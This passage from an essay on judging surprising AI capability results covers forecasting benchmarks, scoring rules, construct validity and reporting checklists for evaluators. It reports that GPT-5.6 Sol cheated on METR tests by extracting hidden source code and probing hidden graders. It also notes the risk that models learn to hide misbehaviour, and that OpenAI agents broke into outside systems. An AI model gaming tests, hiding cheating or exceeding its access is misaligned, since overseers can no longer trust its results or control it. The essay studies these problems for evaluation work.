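Using newer prices might explain some of the rest. A system that copied the price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored 1.3 points more than one that copied the price from ten days earlier. That difference is larger than the one between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus cannot tell which competitors looked up newer prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. Its own explanation for one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

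Luck can also explain a success. When Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the price they had been shown, 442 did clearly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better by an ordinary 95% test, and about two forecasters would pass that test by luck even if none had a real edge. Luck is a less convincing explanation here because other people had singled out both before the analysis, but the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

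Even the choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as measles cases during an outbreak. If 4,000 cases occur, forecasts of 5,000 and 40,000 both correctly put the number above 1,000, but the second is much further from the truth. For long-range forecasts in a strategy game, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was +0.45 when the researchers scored yes-or-no answers and −0.42 when they used a score that takes the size of errors into account.

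The more capable models tended to spot the growth and extrapolate it too far. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Anyone who measures intelligence by prediction would therefore have to specify which predictions count and how to score them.

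### Construct validity

In psychology, *construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to measure. An arithmetic test written in English has poor construct validity for children who don't read English, because a low score may reflect their reading. Even if the scores are accurate, it is a mistake to call them a measure of arithmetic.

One way to improve construct validity is to separately measure skills that affect the score but aren't what the test is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues ask models to forecast a strategy game from a written report of its current state, and also ask them questions whose answers are in the report. The nine models they examined most closely got nearly all of these questions right, so misreading the report cannot explain much of their forecasting error.

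For the factory fire, construct validity depends on which of the five explanations is true:

| Explanation | What the correct date is evidence of | What to expect from the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from data the system had | Skill at forecasting fires from inspection reports and schedules | Success where similar documents exist |
| A hidden pathway | Access to private e-mails, and perhaps skill at picking out the relevant one | Success until someone closes the route |
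| The system's own influence on the event | Power to affect what people or machines do | Success as long as somebody acts on the answers |
| Luck or selection | Nothing about the model | A hit rate close to the base rate |
| A false or embellished report | Nothing about the model | No reason to expect success |

An investigator who writes only that "the model predicted the fire" has not said which of these claims the evidence supports. The same applies to the date Grok gave. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story carried by Space War in June 2026, reports a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that the US military was using a government version of Grok in its targeting programme. Like the military's reported use of Claude, this is a reason to check for a hidden pathway but not evidence of one.

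A test may also cover too little of what people want to measure. Paleka and colleagues list 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A high score on such a set might mainly reflect skill at extrapolating conflict statistics.

An average score can hide the kind of ability that an unexplained prediction suggests. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the even-odds questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. A second knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the even-odds questions, scoring 0.15 on those and averaging about 0.1. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first one's ability is far more remarkable.

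### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In forecasting, testers often have to guess how a system got its answer. METR (2026) could often see how a model got its results and still could not settle on a measurement. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

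Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The result depended on how it counted those attempts:

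| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success treats stealing an answer as equivalent to doing days of work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

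How to score a stolen answer depends on the claim being made. A company that wants software written should count it as a failure. A security team might want a separate count of how often the model found and exploited a weakness in the test, since that is also an ability. Neither should report an estimate without saying how it counted cheating, because the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

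METR still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The standard estimate also assumes that METR noticed the cheating. METR writes that it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehavior from future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model had become more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

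### What carries over to other questions

People usually want forecasts to help them make decisions, so they need answers to "if" questions. These can be *conditional* (how likely is an event, given that something else happens?) or *causal* (what would happen if someone changed one thing and left everything else alone?). The two kinds can have different answers. Suppose factory owners tend to buy new dust extractors after a near miss. Factories with new extractors might then have more fires than others, even though every extractor makes its factory safer.

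According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. This account is second-hand, and models have improved since the test. Experts at the institute told the blog that they expected gradual progress and that AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

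Causal forecasts are hard to grade because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the institute avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. They save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's government, and let the altered game continue.

In small trials, Lee and colleagues found that all nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change. But when the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 about a real change of government, its Brier score was 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. Its score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when they used similar wording about a change that made no difference. The two findings are compatible if the altered games were much harder to predict, and the researchers describe these trials only as demonstrations.

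A larger study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds. The models had to forecast ordinary quantities, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predict the effects of changes. In the table, 0 is the score of a simple baseline, such as extending the trend or predicting no effect. The last row is an estimate of the score a forecaster could achieve if it knew everything about the game except its future random events.

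| Forecaster | Ordinary quantities | Hidden traits | Direction of an effect | Size of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

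GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting ordinary quantities but no better than chance at predicting hidden traits. Most models could predict better than chance whether a change would raise or lower a quantity, but all eleven misjudged the size of effects so badly that they would have scored better by predicting no effect. They changed their forecasts about as much after a meaningless edit to the game as after a real one.

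In another trial, four models advised an AI player. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 improved its plans by an estimated 1.4 and 1.3 points, while advice from Kimi K3, the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, made them 0.7 points worse. The trial covered only 36 worlds, so these figures are imprecise.

These results come from a game, but they may be relevant to the real world. Overall scores on CivWorldBench correlated with scores on real forecasting benchmarks at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison involved only four to six models. The combined correlation was 0.73, about the same as the correlation with a general index of AI ability (0.76).

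Some failures to carry over can be seen before any outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a fire this week and a 20% chance of a fire this month. A bettor could charge the model 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there is a fire this week, and pay it 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there is a fire this month. Because a fire this week is also a fire this month, the bettor gains at least 10 cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used forecasts about share prices to calculate how much money a bettor could be certain of making from each model. The models' forecasts became less consistent when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times as large.

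*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability varied greatly with the topic and wording of the questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, even the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. Correctly predicting the dates of many fires would therefore be weak evidence that a model could predict wars or identify which factories should replace their dust extractors.

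### Two errors and who pays for them

Assessors can credit a leak as an ability, or they can dismiss a real ability as a leak.

The first error harms people who rely on the result. A manager who cancels the night patrol whenever the model predicts no fire is left unprotected when the technician takes the laptop home. Customers pay for forecasting skill the model does not have, and developers who report their scores honestly lose business. The leak also stays open, so the people whose e-mails reached the server remain exposed.

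The second error deprives people of warnings they could have used and the developer of credit it deserves. If the ability is dangerous, most of the harm falls on outsiders who had no part in the assessment. For example, a model might break into a computer system during a test, and the assessor might blame a flaw in the test even though the model could also break into a hospital's system.

A developer may benefit from either error. It can sell more if customers wrongly believe a useful result came from ability, and it can avoid restrictions if regulators wrongly believe a dangerous result came from a faulty test. Assessors should therefore demand the same evidence for an explanation whether it helps or hurts the developer.

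Whether to take a precaution depends on the stakes as well as the assessor's best guess. Suppose keeping a model offline for a month would cost $10 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the model has a certain dangerous ability. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the ability is above 0.2%, so someone who thinks the ability very unlikely could still favour the precaution. But in the earlier coin-toss example, the probability of an unknown ability never rose above 1 in 10,000, a twentieth of that threshold. The same run of hits made a hidden pathway almost certain, so the money would be better spent on finding and closing it.

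### Acting before the question is settled

OpenAI set a precedent in August 2026 by taking precautions before it was sure what a model could do. Reuters reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, and that it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, an assessment that supported its earlier decision.

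A sceptic can object that such a policy rewards unfounded claims. Almost nothing can be ruled out completely. If being unable to rule something out were reason enough to act, electricity companies would have to prepare for a global blackout on 27 April 2027 because some chatbots have named that date. A company could also attract attention and investment by hinting that its model may be dangerously powerful, and a competitor could delay a product with an unsupported accusation.

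The objection is a good reason to take precautions only after an observation that is more likely if the ability exists than if it does not. Chatbots can produce dates for blackouts whether or not one is coming, so the 2027 date does not meet this standard. Astra was different because some of OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems, so the concern did not depend on an unknown kind of ability. The precaution should also end after a stated test or date unless new evidence supports it. These conditions do not fully solve the problem, because the developer often runs the tests and chooses which results to publish.

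### Tests and filters that depend on withholding information

Developers use *held-out tests*, whose questions they keep out of the training data, to check that a model has not just memorised the answers. They may also remove dangerous facts, such as instructions for making a weapon, from the training data. Both methods depend on the model being unable to reconstruct what developers withheld.

That assumption can fail, as it did with the models that named Paris from distances alone and those that recovered patients' race from X-rays. Even if every statement of a fact is deleted, a model may still be able to infer it from correlated text. If a filter had caught 99% of the 5,045 distance examples for Paris, about 50 would have remained, and three exact distances are usually enough to locate a city. The models in that experiment might have failed with so few noisy examples, but a model that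 reasons better might have succeeded. To be certain that a model could not infer a dangerous fact, a developer would have to delete everything correlated with it, which could include a large part of ordinary chemistry or biology.

Reconstruction has different consequences for held-out tests and data filters. In a held-out mathematics test, the testers want the model to work out the answers, so the test fails only if the model gets them in some other way, as Sol did when it extracted the hidden source code. A data filter fails however the model recovers the fact. If a model states a fact that its developers removed, they should restrict access without waiting to learn whether the filter missed a document or the model inferred the fact. They still need to find out which happened to choose a remedy, because a better filter would help only if a document was missed.

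Current models may not be very good at such reconstruction. Li and colleagues asked models to infer three hidden rules of each Freeciv world, including how often disasters happened. The best model scored 0.17, where 0 is the baseline and 0.93 the estimated ceiling. But Sol scored 0.52 with a manual and tools, compared with 0.16 without them. So a filter that seems to work when developers test a model alone could fail when a user gives the model reference books and software.

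Developers could directly measure how well a model recovers facts that were filtered out of its training data. They could use the filter they use for dangerous facts to remove fifty harmless ones, train the model, and then ask it for those harmless facts, giving it the tools that users will have. If it recovers many more than it would by guessing, they should not assume that the dangerous facts are safely hidden.

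### What to report beside a surprising result

An evaluator who publishes a surprising result should report the following facts with it:

1. **The prediction and its date.** This includes the exact wording, the rule for counting a hit and evidence of when the system produced the answer.
2. **All the attempts.** Readers need the number of questions, models and repeated runs, including the misses, and the reason the evaluator chose this result to publish.
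3. **The score of a simple competitor.** On ForecastBench this would be the score for copying the market price, and for fires it would be the base rate with any known trend.
4. **What the system could use.** The evaluator should list the training cutoff, prompts, files, tools and people involved, and say what share of planted leaks the audit found.
5. **What the system could affect.** If anyone could read or act on the answer before the event, the evaluator should say so.
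6. **The result under each reasonable way of counting.** METR's three estimates are a good model, and forecasters can do the same with different scoring rules.
7. **The range of conditions.** Ordinary, conditional and causal questions need separate scores, as do different subjects and lengths of time.
8. **Who controlled the test.** Readers should know who paid for it, who could block publication and whether outsiders can repeat it.
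9. **The explanations that remain.** For each one, the evaluator should name an observation that would count against it, such as a fall in the hit rate after the technician removes the laptop.
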